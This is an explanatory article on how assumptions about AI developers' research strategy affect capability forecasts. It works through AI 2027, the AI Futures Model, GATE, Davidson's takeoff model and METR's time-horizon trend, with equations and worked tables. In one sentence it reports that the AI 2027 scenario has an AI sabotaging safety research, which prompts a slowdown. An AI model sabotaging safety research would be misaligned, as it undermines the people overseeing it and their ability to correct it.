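# How assumptions about AI developers' research strategy shape forecasts of AI capabilities

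## What does a capability forecast assume about what AI developers will do?

An AI capability forecast is an estimate of when AI systems will first be able to do a specified kind of work, such as all the programming at a software company. Governments, investors and AI companies plan around such estimates. The date depends partly on technical facts, such as how much computation an ability requires, and partly on how a small number of companies decide to use their chips, staff and time. Forecasters have to make assumptions about those decisions, and many do so without mentioning them.

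*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025), a well-known forecast, explicitly states part of its assumption about AI developers. It estimates when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that does the company's coding as well as its best engineers, much faster and in many copies. The estimate applies only if there is no large catastrophe, no significant disruption to supply chains, and "no government or self-imposed slowdown".

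The forecast accompanied *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, because its executives expect to outrun American and Chinese competitors by automating their own work. By early 2026 in the story, the company is improving its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI help, and it commits further to this strategy with its next model. So the forecast assumes that developers will not slow down, and the scenario adds the assumption that they will put research automation first. The later dates in the story would not follow if OpenBrain had used the same chips for cheaper chatbots.

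### Basic terms

In AI forecasting, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, usually given as a probability distribution over dates. Lifland's overall timeline for the superhuman coder in April 2025 had its midpoint at 2030 and an 80% interval from 2026 to beyond 2050, so quoting only a single year would omit most of the forecast.

A milestone is a defined level of capability whose arrival date someone is forecasting. The superhuman coder milestone is reached when an AI company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks on average 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition covers writing the code for an experiment but not deciding which experiment to run. Later forecasts from the same group use two other milestones: the automated coder, an AI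 that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project, and the superhuman AI researcher, which can fully automate AI research.

Two stages of training come up often. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict very large amounts of data, mostly text. Given "Pleased to meet", it learns to continue with "you". In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and the training process adjusts it based on its scores. For a coding task, the score might be the share of automated tests that the model's program passes.

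Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a developer triples the computation in a training run, and its newer algorithms need half as much computation for the same result, effective compute grows sixfold. The concept is convenient but somewhat shaky, because comparing the efficiency of two algorithms requires a way to tell when two models are equally capable. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, conceded that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability looks more and more doubtful.

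Experiment compute is the computing power a developer uses to try out research ideas, rather than for final training runs or serving customers. For example, a team might test a new training method on twenty small models before trying it on a large one, and the computing power used for those twenty tests is experiment compute. Developers use large amounts of it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs took less than half of the computing budget for research and development at all three. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and other research.

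An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Cotra recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon at the start of 2026. It succeeded on about half of software tasks that would take a human engineer around five hours. If the required success rate is 80% instead of 50%, the horizon is about a fifth as long.

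Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. If a laboratory has a hundred candidate ideas but only enough chips to test ten, faster programming will not help much, but a researcher with better taste will pick more of the ideas that work.

### Forecasting methods and what each takes for granted

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sorts methods for forecasting advanced AI into five types: trusting experts, weighing arguments, extrapolating revenue, anchoring on the brain's computing power, and extrapolating benchmarks.

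Expert surveys ask AI researchers for dates or probabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, reports that in a 2023 survey the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Each respondent assumed something about what laboratories would do in the meantime, but those assumptions can't be recovered from the median. A researcher who expects funding to collapse can give the same year as one who expects a technical obstacle.

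In early 2026, the community median forecast on the platform Metaculus was that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can do most human intellectual work), would arrive in about 2033. The question resolves on what actually happens, so a careful participant has to allow for the chance that developers or governments slow AI progress. Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast sets that chance aside, so comparing the two dates would be misleading even if both used the same milestone.

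Judgement from arguments means collecting the reasons for and against fast progress and weighing them by intuition. One such argument is about whether current methods can reach human-level ability or lack something, such as the capacity to keep learning after training. Every argument of this kind assumes something about what developers will do. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls the intuition that led Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, towards 2027. It was that AI was already very good at most things other than carrying out long tasks over many steps, and the main job left was to train it for those. This gives a date only if developers do that training, which was reasonable to assume given how valuable such systems would be to sell.

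Revenue extrapolation extends the growth of AI companies' income until it reaches the scale of the world economy. At the end of 2025 the leading companies earned roughly $20 billion a year, and the total was growing about 4.1-fold annually. The AI Futures Project calculated that revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031 at this rate. The method assumes that developers will keep turning capability into sales. If a company moved half its chips from serving customers to internal research, it might advance faster while earning less, and a forecaster extrapolating its revenue would wrongly predict slower progress. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its own later version of the method leaves out the share of computing power used to run models for customers. Its forecasters try to correct for this by judgement when they choose the growth rate.

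Forecasts anchored on the brain estimate how much computation human-level AI needs by comparison with the human brain, then project when that much will be available. Hans Moravec, who pioneered the approach, predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated the computation needed to train a system like the brain, allowed for improving algorithms, and reached a median of 2050. These forecasts implicitly assume that some developer will pay for the required computation and use it for training. Epoch AI's finding shows why this assumption matters, since a developer can have the chips for a very large training run and choose not to make one.

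Benchmark extrapolation continues the trend of AI scores on a set of tests. The best-known trend comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It tracks the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes about half the time. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Extending the trend implicitly assumes that developers will keep increasing computing power and research staff at roughly past rates, that their methods will keep turning those inputs into longer horizons, and that they will keep caring about software engineering, which the tests measure.

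Even in an elaborate forecast, guesses about what companies and investors will do can be easy to miss, because they are entered as numbers of months or rates of growth. Lifland and Jurkovic's second method starts from the date when AI is expected to master a benchmark of AI research tasks, then adds the months needed to close each remaining gap between the benchmark and real work. One gap is specialisation, the step from general coding to the exact projects inside an AI company. Lifland allows 1.7 months for it and Jurkovic 0.4, reasoning that adapting a model to a particular use seldom takes long. These estimates assume that the company will train its models on its own internal work, as OpenBrain does. The forecast also subtracts about a month because companies may have better models than they have released, which is an assumption about release policy. And it halves the growth of computing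 power from 2029, on the assumption that investors will not keep increasing their spending indefinitely if no superhuman coder has been built.

### Four kinds of strategic assumption

Here, "research strategy" means a developer's choices about methods, resources, aims and speed. These choices can vary independently, and a forecast may be explicit about one but not the others.

Most trend-based forecasts assume that the large companies will keep using big neural networks, pretraining and RL, and improve them step by step. Sarma and colleagues say that whether this approach will be enough is arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. Some people expect more computation and data, with incremental improvements, to be enough. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, holds that language models that generate text one piece at a time cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack an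 internal model of the world and the ability to plan, and he has proposed a different design. For someone who shares LeCun's view, the date of human-level AI depends heavily on when developers with real resources take up an alternative, which hardly matters to those who expect the current approach to be enough.

A capability forecast assumes some division of a company's chips and people among competing uses. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), another supplement to *AI 2027*, projects that in 2027 the leading company will use 35% of its computing power for research experiments, 20% for generating training data, and 5 to 10% for running the AI systems that do the research. Pretraining and serving outside customers both get a smaller share than in 2024, though they still grow in absolute terms. Dean warns that these figures depend on the rapid progress in the scenario. This makes the projection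 somewhat circular, because the company shifts chips to automated research once its AI is good at research, and its AI improves quickly partly because of that shift. The projection is therefore better read as a description of what the scenario requires than as independent evidence that a real company would allocate its chips this way.

The aim is what a developer wants its systems to be good at, which might be AI research itself, products for paying customers, or science. OpenBrain's first internal model, Agent-1, is good at many things but outstanding at helping with AI research, because the company optimised it for that. FutureHouse, a nonprofit founded in 2023, aims to build an AI scientist that forms hypotheses and directs experiments. The aim is distinct from the division of resources, since a company can change its aim by training on different tasks without changing its budget. A change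 of aim can also bring one milestone closer while delaying another. A laboratory that trains mainly on biology problems may produce a system that is excellent at biology but reach the automated coder later than it otherwise would have.

The pace is how fast developers choose to improve capabilities, compared with how fast they could. Choosing to go slower than possible is called a deliberate slowdown, or pacing. *AI 2027* includes one in the more hopeful of its two endings, where a committee of company and government figures votes to slow down after signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research. By then the company has already automated its coding, so the slowdown affects later events but not the date of the superhuman coder.

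Forecasters have not always been clear, even to themselves, about which pace of progress they were assuming. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its supplementary materials had implied that its dates allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention. In practice, its forecasters had not thought much about the question, and some had explicitly assumed no such slowdowns. Since then, their dates have been conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The earlier dates were probably too early as predictions of what would actually happen, by an amount that nobody had worked out.

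In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In the same post they urge companies to pause or pace their work, so they hope this assumption proves wrong. Their forecast of what will happen if nobody slows down can itself be an argument for slowing down. Zvi Mowshowitz, who is not part of that group, puts the chance of reaching that milestone in 2027 at a little under one half in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He also says that timelines get longer if companies or governments act together to limit the rate of advance.

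### Combining strategies in one probability

A forecaster who wants a single number, with no conditions attached, has to average over the strategies that developers might follow. The rule is the law of total probability:

P(milestone by t) = Σₛ P(s) × P(milestone by t | s)

Here s is a strategy, P(s) is the probability that developers follow it, and P(milestone by t | s) is the probability of reaching the milestone by date t if they do. The sum runs over a list of strategies that must not overlap and must together cover every possibility.

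The following numbers are invented, for some milestone "by 2030".

| Strategy | Probability of the strategy | Chance of the milestone by 2030 under it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research automation first | 0.5 | 60% | 30% |
| Products first | 0.3 | 30% | 9% |
| Deliberate slowdown | 0.2 | 10% | 2% |
| Total | 1.0 | | 41% |

The overall chance is 41%. A forecaster who excludes a slowdown, as Lifland and Jurkovic do, would drop the third row and divide the remaining 39% by the remaining weight of 0.8, which gives about 49%. Both figures come from the same beliefs, but someone who saw them in separate headlines might think the forecasters disagreed about technology.

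Uncertainty about developers' strategy affects the forecast only when the conditional chances differ, and the effect is proportional to the difference. If the middle column read 40% in every row, the total would be 40% whatever the weights, and guessing developers' plans would not improve the forecast. With the example's actual figures, moving a tenth of the weight from "products first" to "research automation first" raises the total by 0.1 × (60 − 30), or 3 percentage points. Moving the same weight from "deliberate slowdown" to "research automation first" raises it by 5 points. No choice of weights can take the total below 10% or above 60%.

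Strategy affects the chance of reaching a milestone more for some dates and milestones than for others. For a date next month, the chances under each strategy may all be close to zero, and for a date far enough away they may all be close to one, unless a slowdown becomes permanent or some strategy never leads to the milestone. For dates in between, strategy can change the chance a great deal. Whether a company puts research or customers first may make little difference to when it has a good coding assistant, since both strategies call for one, but it may matter much more to when the company can automate its research.

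The formula is harder to apply to real cases than to the invented one. A company could pursue "research automation first" and "deliberate slowdown" at once, because the first is an aim and the second is a pace, so a careful forecaster would have to define each row as a combination of aim and pace. Strategies also change in response to results, as in *AI 2027*, where the vote happens because of what the AI has started to do. A plan such as "race until there are warning signs, then slow down" therefore has to count as one strategy, with its own row. When several companies are competing, each row has to describe what all of them do, since the milestone arrives when any one of them reaches it.

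The conditional probabilities also carry a lot of uncertainty unrelated to strategy. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing one technical parameter in the AI Futures Model, which governs whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Developers' behaviour is held fixed across this 21-year range, so knowing every company's plans would not narrow it.

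This is a good reason to publish the rows as well as the total. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters organise their work around conditional questions, such as how a timeline changes with investment or diplomatic arrangements, because officials want to know what their decisions would change. Separate rows also let readers substitute their own weights. Someone who accepts every conditional probability in the table, but puts the chance of a deliberate slowdown at 50% and keeps the ratio between the other two strategies' probabilities the same, gets a total of 29% instead of 41%.

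## How do forecasting models represent developers' choices?

To fill in a table like the one above, a forecaster needs the chance of reaching the milestone under each strategy, and mathematical models are one source of such figures. These models use numbers such as growth rates, shares of computing power and numbers of months, so a plan like "put research before products" affects the forecast only if it changes one of those numbers. Some models have an obvious input for a change of plan. In others, the plan is part of a trend that the forecaster continues, and some plans aren't represented by any number.

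### Biological anchors and the largest training run

Cotra's 2020 report forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. With the requirement set by comparison with the brain, Cotra projected how much computation the largest training run would have available in each future year. In outline, the projection multiplies three quantities:

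effective compute of the largest run = money spent on it × computation per dollar × efficiency of the algorithms

The milestone arrives when this product passes the requirement. Developers' choices enter through the money spent, which follows a projected curve.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the requirement is about 1,000 times the effective compute of today's largest run, which is ten doublings away. If effective compute doubles every eight months, the wait is 80 months. If developers spend only a quarter of the projected amount but keep raising it at the projected rate, they need two more doublings, which take another 16 months. If they instead raise spending so slowly that effective compute takes 16 months to double, the wait becomes 160 months. A forecast of this kind therefore depends more on how long developers keep increasing their budgets than on the size of any one budget.

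Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* has a similar structure. It estimates the computation requirement differently, then combines that estimate with separate, user-adjustable projections of investment, algorithmic progress, and the supply and cost of computing power.

Both models assume that algorithms improve along a projected curve, which is based on past research and doesn't depend on what researchers do next. If a company moved its entire research staff to product work, the forecast date would stay the same unless someone manually changed the curve.

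### How research effort becomes better software

Later models make the efficiency of algorithms depend on research. They start from the definition of effective compute:

A = S × C

Here A is effective compute, C is training compute, and S is software efficiency, meaning how much each unit of computation achieves compared with a reference year. Software efficiency then grows according to an equation of this form:

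g = θ × R^λ × S^(−β)

- g is the growth rate of software efficiency.
- R is research effort.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets how productive research is overall.
- λ (lambda) sets how strongly growth responds to effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only about 52%.
- β (beta) sets how quickly further gains get harder as software improves.

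Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy, adapts this equation from Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth. The AI Futures Model also uses a version of it, with a median value for β of about 0.3. With that value, once software has become ten times as efficient, the same effort produces about half as much growth, so steady growth requires increasing effort.

In an interview with AXRP, Lifland says that even an AI that could speed up today's research a million times would make very little progress if algorithms were already close to the best possible, because few improvements would be left to find.

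Research effort has to come from something. In *GATE* it is simply the amount of money invested in research. The AI Futures Model builds it from labour and experiment compute, using what economists call a constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function:

R = T × [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- T is research taste, which determines how much a company learns from each experiment.
- K is experiment compute.
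- L is coding labour, from humans and AI together.
- α (alpha) is the weight on experiment compute, between 0 and 1.
- ρ (rho) sets how easily labour and compute can replace each other. It is below zero in this model, which means that a shortage of either one holds back the whole effort.

The AI Futures Model also scales down K and L before combining them, because each addition helps a company less than the last. It takes roughly the square root of labour, so quadrupling the number of programmers working in parallel only doubles the labour counted.

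Without that shrinkage, and with α at 0.5, ρ at −0.4, and labour, compute and taste all at 1, R is also 1. Doubling labour then raises research effort by 38%, while halving experiment compute lowers it by 31%. Doing both lowers it by about 9%, so hiring twice as many programmers would not make up for losing half the experiment compute. Even unlimited labour would raise R only to about 5.7. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives the same ceiling, rounded to six times today's speed, and shows that it depends heavily on ρ.

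In a forecasting model with these equations, a company's strategy can change several variables. The company can assign chips to the final training run, which raises C; to experiments, which raises K; or to AI programmers, which raises L. Chips that serve customers raise none of the three. The final training run produces a better AI model now, while experiments raise S, which makes every later training run more effective.

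### Davidson's full takeoff model

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, connected research to AI progress in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a report on how fast AI might transform the economy. Epoch AI programmed the report's model and ran its simulations. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the online version, in which readers can enter their own parameters.

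According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson estimated the compute required for AGI using the same method as Cotra, then added the effect of AI on research. Davidson's model splits software and hardware research into many tasks. A central parameter is the gap between the effective compute needed to automate 20% of those tasks and the amount needed to automate all of them. If the gap is small, AI goes from a useful assistant to doing all the research within a few doublings of effective compute.

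The model then runs in a loop. The amount of research done depends on the share of tasks AI can do, the compute available to run AI, and the compute available for experiments. This research raises software efficiency, which raises effective compute, which lets AI do more of the tasks. With Davidson's original settings, the model's forecast date for AGI was 2040.

The loop makes developers' priorities matter in a way they did not in Cotra's forecast. A company brings forward the next improvement by using its AI systems for research instead of renting them all out to customers. How much computing power goes to running AI systems as researchers is therefore an assumption about strategy, even though it looks like a technical input.

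In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden built a simpler model of what happens after AI has automated AI research. The model holds computing power constant and makes a company's research labour proportional to the level of its software. It therefore assumes a strategy in which the company keeps the same share of its AI systems working on research as they improve.

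### GATE: a planner instead of companies

*GATE* represents choices very differently, because it has no AI companies in it. A "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who runs the whole economy, decides how much of the economy's output people consume and how much goes into chips, hardware research, software research, and other capital such as factories. The planner also divides computing power between training AI and running it. The rule is to make the following total as large as possible:

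∫ e^(−(δ − n)t) × [c(t)^(1−η) − 1] / (1 − η) dt

The integral runs from today into the indefinite future. c(t) is consumption per person at time t, δ (delta) is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, n is population growth, and η (eta) sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The planner maximises the well-being a typical household gets from consumption, giving less weight to later years.

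The planner invests in AI because AI can do people's work. In *GATE*, AI starts to automate more tasks once effective compute passes a threshold, and it automates all of them at a higher threshold. Between the two thresholds, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same share of tasks. If the thresholds were 10,000-fold apart, for example, AI would have automated half of the remaining tasks after a 100-fold increase. The idea of this gap comes from Davidson's model.

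More training lets AI do new kinds of task, while more running capacity puts more "digital workers" on tasks that AI can already do. The planner can also partly substitute running for training by letting a model work for longer on each problem. In one example from *GATE*, using 100 times as much computation on a task has the same effect as training the model with ten times as much computation. The planner picks the combination that is best for the household, so the optimisation determines the division between building better AI and using existing AI, which real companies argue about internally.

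The model calculates the planner's behaviour, so a user can change it only indirectly. Lowering the discount rate makes the planner more willing to give up consumption now for research. A user can also cap the size of training runs, which could represent regulation or a deliberate slowdown. The "R&D wedge" makes research seem less rewarding to the planner than it is. With a wedge of 4, the planner treats $4 billion of research spending as though it had the effect of $1 billion, and invests less. The wedge represents the position of private companies, which pay for research although part of the benefit goes to others.

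In the basic version of *GATE*, the planner also knows exactly how much computation full automation will take. An optional extension makes the planner uncertain whether automation will stall partway. The planner then usually invests more cautiously until AI passes the points where it might have stalled. According to the AI Futures Project, *GATE* predicts AGI in 2034 with median parameters and no adjustments of this kind.

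A planner is a reasonable benchmark for what an economy could do if it invested well, and *GATE* suggests that the result may be a fair forecast if the important markets are competitive. A planner is much less useful for estimating how a particular company's strategy would affect the timing of AI capabilities. The model can't represent a company that overspends to beat a rival or holds back a finished system to keep an advantage, and its documentation lists both kinds of omission among its limitations. It also represents research effort as a single sum of money, so a user can't shift chips from training to experiments while holding the total budget fixed.

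### The two AI 2027 methods

The forecast behind *AI 2027* was published a month after *GATE* and relied much less on economics. Its simpler method, time-horizon extension, estimates how long AI will take to get from the tasks it could do in early 2025 to those a superhuman coder must be able to do.

Lifland and Jurkovic started from the 80% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 15 minutes. Lifland's central estimate was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years on METR's tests, counting 2,000 working hours to the year. That is 80,000 times as long, so it would take a little over 16 doublings. Both forecasters expected the horizon to double about every 4.5 months, and at a constant pace those doublings would take about six years. Lifland put a 45% chance on each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, which would shorten the total to about three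 years. These figures leave out the method's smaller adjustments and the help that AI gives to research along the way.

The doubling time in this calculation includes an implicit assumption about developers' strategy. METR's doubling time was seven months over 2019 to 2025, but about three and a half months from 2024 onwards. Lifland and Jurkovic mention that developers had begun to train their models more heavily to act as agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, which could explain the faster pace. Their figure of 4.5 months is a compromise between the two rates. Lifland's 16 doublings would take more than nine years at seven months each, and less than five years at three and a half. If the change in training caused the faster pace, this method's forecast could shift by several years depending on whether developers can and will keep expanding that training.

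The more detailed method, called "benchmarks and gaps", uses the benchmark RE-Bench. AI has mastered RE-Bench when its score is about as good as the best human could achieve in eight hours. The central estimates for the remaining gaps, in months of progress, were as follows.

| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
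| Working without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The company's own specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of central estimates | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch gave separate estimates. They allowed 18 months for AI to learn to work without ready-made tests, three times Lifland's estimate, partly because AI had relied heavily on checking its scores in RE-Bench. Some of these gaps depend on what developers decide to train for. A company that wanted AI to handle vague instructions could build training tasks with vague instructions, so the estimates include a guess about how hard developers will try to do this.

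A "month" in the table is a month of progress at the 2024 pace, so the simulation has to convert it into calendar time. The assumption that AI automates research has a large effect on this conversion. Lifland's central estimate was that a superhuman coder would make software progress 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic's was 5.5. Both attributed half of AI progress to software and half to computing power, so Lifland's figure makes overall progress about 4.75 times as fast. The simulation gradually approaches this speed as the gaps close. This speedup would not apply to a company that sold its best coding agents but didn't use them in its own research.

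The same method slows progress if the superhuman coder takes too long. As well as halving the growth of computing power from 2029, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that research staff would grow more slowly from about 2028. If r is the speed of progress with AI's help, the simulation replaces it with

√[(r × 0.5) × (r − 0.5)]

With no help from AI, r is 1 and the formula gives 0.5, so progress is half as fast. If AI has already tripled the speed, r is 3 and the formula gives 1.94, only about 35% below 3. A hiring slowdown therefore matters less to a company with capable AI. The formula is a rough compromise between two simple ways of combining people and AI, chosen for convenience.

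In May 2025 Lifland revised both methods to use labour, computing power and diminishing returns much as Davidson had. The revision moved the central dates more than a year later.

### The AI Futures Model's three stages

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 combines METR's trend with the equations for software and research effort. It starts from a projection of the leading company's computing power and staff in each year, and divides the computing power between training, experiments and AI programmers in fixed percentages. Unlike *GATE*'s planner, the company in this model never changes these percentages, although a user can enter different values and run the model again.

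These projections include a judgement about how long companies can keep growing at their recent pace. Lifland told AXRP that Anthropic's research staff had been roughly tripling each year, which could not continue into the 2030s, and that growth in investment and chip production would also have to slow. If AI has not automated much work by then, progress in the model slows, which lengthens the tail of late dates in Lifland's distribution.

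The model begins with the automation of coding. It treats METR's time horizon trend as a function of effective compute instead of date, so the horizon depends on what developers have put into their models. It then extends the trend until the horizon is long enough for an automated coder, which gives the effective compute required.

During this stage, AI takes over a growing share of coding tasks. The added coding labour increases research effort, which raises software efficiency and brings AI closer to the requirement. The effect is modest at first because different coding tasks don't substitute well for each other. If AI can write test scripts instantly but humans still have to debug the training system, debugging limits how fast the work goes. The stage ends when AI could replace all the company's programmers while using no more than 5% of the company's computing power.

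In the next stage, AI automates research taste. Once coding takes almost no time, experiments are limited by the chips available to run them, and faster coding helps less and less. Better taste still helps, because a company with twice the taste learns twice as much from the same chips.

In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of a typical one. AI systems first replace the researchers with the worst taste, which barely changes the company's average, and later surpass the best. How long this stage takes depends on how good the automated coder's taste already is, how fast it improves, and how much automated coding has sped up research. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human's taste and needs only 1% of the company's computing power.

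After that, AI does all the research, and whether progress speeds up or slows down depends largely on two quantities. The first is β from the growth equation. In the AI Futures Model, raising software efficiency tenfold takes β tenfold increases in the company's research stock, which is its accumulated research effort. The second is m, the number of tenfold increases in research effort that the company gets, through better taste, from a tenfold increase in software efficiency. If m is larger than β, each improvement raises research effort by more than the next improvement requires, and progress accelerates even with no new chips.

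The AI Futures Project works out how the time between successive doublings of research speed changes, if taste is the only thing improving:

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

Each doubling takes b times as long as the one before. With Lifland's median parameters, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so b is about 1.2 and each doubling takes about 20% longer. In 38% of the simulations, b is below 1 and the doublings get faster. Growth in computing power and better coding also speed up progress, so AI can still become much more capable within a few years even if the doublings slow down.

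Strategy matters in all three stages of the model. Before the automated coder arrives, most of the progress comes from people and chips, so the important decisions are how many researchers to hire and how to divide the chips. After that, the model assumes that the company immediately puts its AI to work on research and keeps it there. The third stage's result, in particular, describes a company that has chosen self-improvement. It would not apply to one that used its superhuman AI researchers mainly to design medicines.

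### What if half the research effort moves to products?

The growth equation makes it possible to estimate how much a change of priorities would delay AI progress. Suppose that developers move half of their research effort, both people and experiment compute, from improving AI in general to work that only makes products cheaper or more convenient. Suppose also that λ is 0.6. Software progress then falls to

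0.5^0.6 ≈ 0.66

or 66% of its previous rate. Developers lose half the effort but only a third of the progress, because the last additions to a large effort contribute less than the first.

Training compute keeps growing as before. If software supplies half of all AI progress and training compute supplies the rest, the total falls to

0.5 × 0.66 + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 0.83

At 83% of the previous speed, a 10-year wait becomes about 12 years. The answer changes with the two assumed numbers.

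| λ | Software's share of progress | Speed of total progress | A 10-year wait becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 83% | 12.0 years |
| 0.6 | 35% | 88% | 11.4 years |
| 0.6 | 15% | 95% | 10.5 years |
| 0.3 | 50% | 91% | 11.0 years |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 13.3 years |

The range of software shares in the table is realistic. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* collects several estimates. Epoch AI attributed between 5% and 40% of the progress in language models to software in one study, and 35% on its website. Anson Ho, the study's first author, informally estimated about 50%, because the published figures left out improvements that developers make after the main training. Lifland raised the software share in the *AI 2027* forecast from 50% to 55% in May 2025.

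The calculation probably overstates the delay because it treats the loss of speed as permanent. In the growth equation, slower progress leaves more of the easy improvements for later, so some of the lost speed comes back. If research effort would otherwise double every year, a company with half the effort is always working at the level it would have reached a year earlier, and its software ends up about a year behind. Since software is only half of progress, the 10-year wait becomes about 10.5 years instead of 12. If effort grows slowly, the delay is closer to that in the simple calculation.

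Research automation has the opposite effect. If AI is about to take over much of the research, a company that improves its AI more slowly also waits longer for the extra labour, which delays it further. The size of this effect depends on how much AI speeds up research. Product work can pay for more chips later, which might make up some of the lost time, but the growth equation has no term for sales.

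Even the longest delay in the table, a little over three years, is small compared with the uncertainty in most forecasts. But the calculation covers only changes in the amount of research. What developers choose to research could matter much more, and these equations are poorly suited to representing that choice.

### Choices that the models leave out

Software efficiency is a single number, so all improvements to algorithms count as the same thing. *GATE* acknowledges that this is a problem, because some improvements only make it cheaper to do what AI can already do, while others let it do something new. A developer who spends a year lowering running costs and one who spends it on a new design could raise software efficiency by the same amount and end up with very different systems. Even if the milestone requires the new design, a model with only one measure of software progress will forecast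 the same date for both.

The AI Futures Model also has no separate input for data. In December 2025, Lifland wrote that the model implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Real developers might run short of suitable data, particularly where they can't fully rely on AI-generated data. Partly for this reason, and partly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, Lifland moved the median date for the automated coder from the model's result of late 2030 to mid-2032.

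Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that the omission could be serious, because most of what researchers have measured as software progress may come from better data. If so, a developer's decision to pay experts to write training problems could matter more than the number of researchers it employs, yet these models would have no separate variable for that decision. The same analysis suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency comes from a few changes that work better in larger training runs. A cut in training compute would then also reduce software efficiency, whereas A = S × C treats software and compute as separate.

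A company in the AI Futures Model also cannot change the kind of research it does to suit its resources. The weight on experiment compute stays the same however much labour the company has. Lifland points out that a company with a vast number of AI researchers and too few chips would have good reason to choose research that needs less computation, such as theoretical work or careful analysis of past experiments. This could make the later stages faster than the model predicts. The AI Futures Project also leaves out the automation of chip design and production. To account for such omissions, Lifland raised the chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%.

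A forecasting model can either fix the percentages of chips that a company assigns to each use or let the company divide them in the best way, but "best" is hard to define. If the goal is to have the most capable AI model at the end of the year, the company should use every chip for experiments until some date in the autumn and then switch them all to training. No real company does this, because it has customers to serve and rivals that release models in the meantime. Fixed percentages are closer to normal behaviour, but they can't represent a company suddenly moving its chips to research because a rival has pulled ahead or because its AI has become good at research.

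Competition also affects other numbers, such as the month that the *AI 2027* forecast subtracts for unreleased models. The scenario has a single leading company. Lifland told AXRP that a closer race would probably shrink the gap between internal and public models, since companies would have more reason to release early. Outsiders would then see new capabilities sooner, even if research went at the same speed.

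## What happens to a trend forecast when developers change how they train models?

Both the simpler *AI 2027* method and the AI Futures Model extend METR's time-horizon trend. That trend became about twice as steep in 2024, when developers began to rely much more on RL. A forecaster has to choose between the old rate and the new one, and the choice should depend on why the rate changed.

### How METR measures a time horizon

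METR's tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has a clear goal, and a program can check the result. To measure a task's difficulty, METR usually pays skilled professionals to attempt it, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. An AI agent then makes six separate attempts at every task, as METR describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and METR fits a curve to the results:

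P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

- t is the time the task takes a human.
- h is the AI's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives a one-half chance of success.
- k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

If h is five hours and k is 0.86, the AI succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 25-hour tasks.

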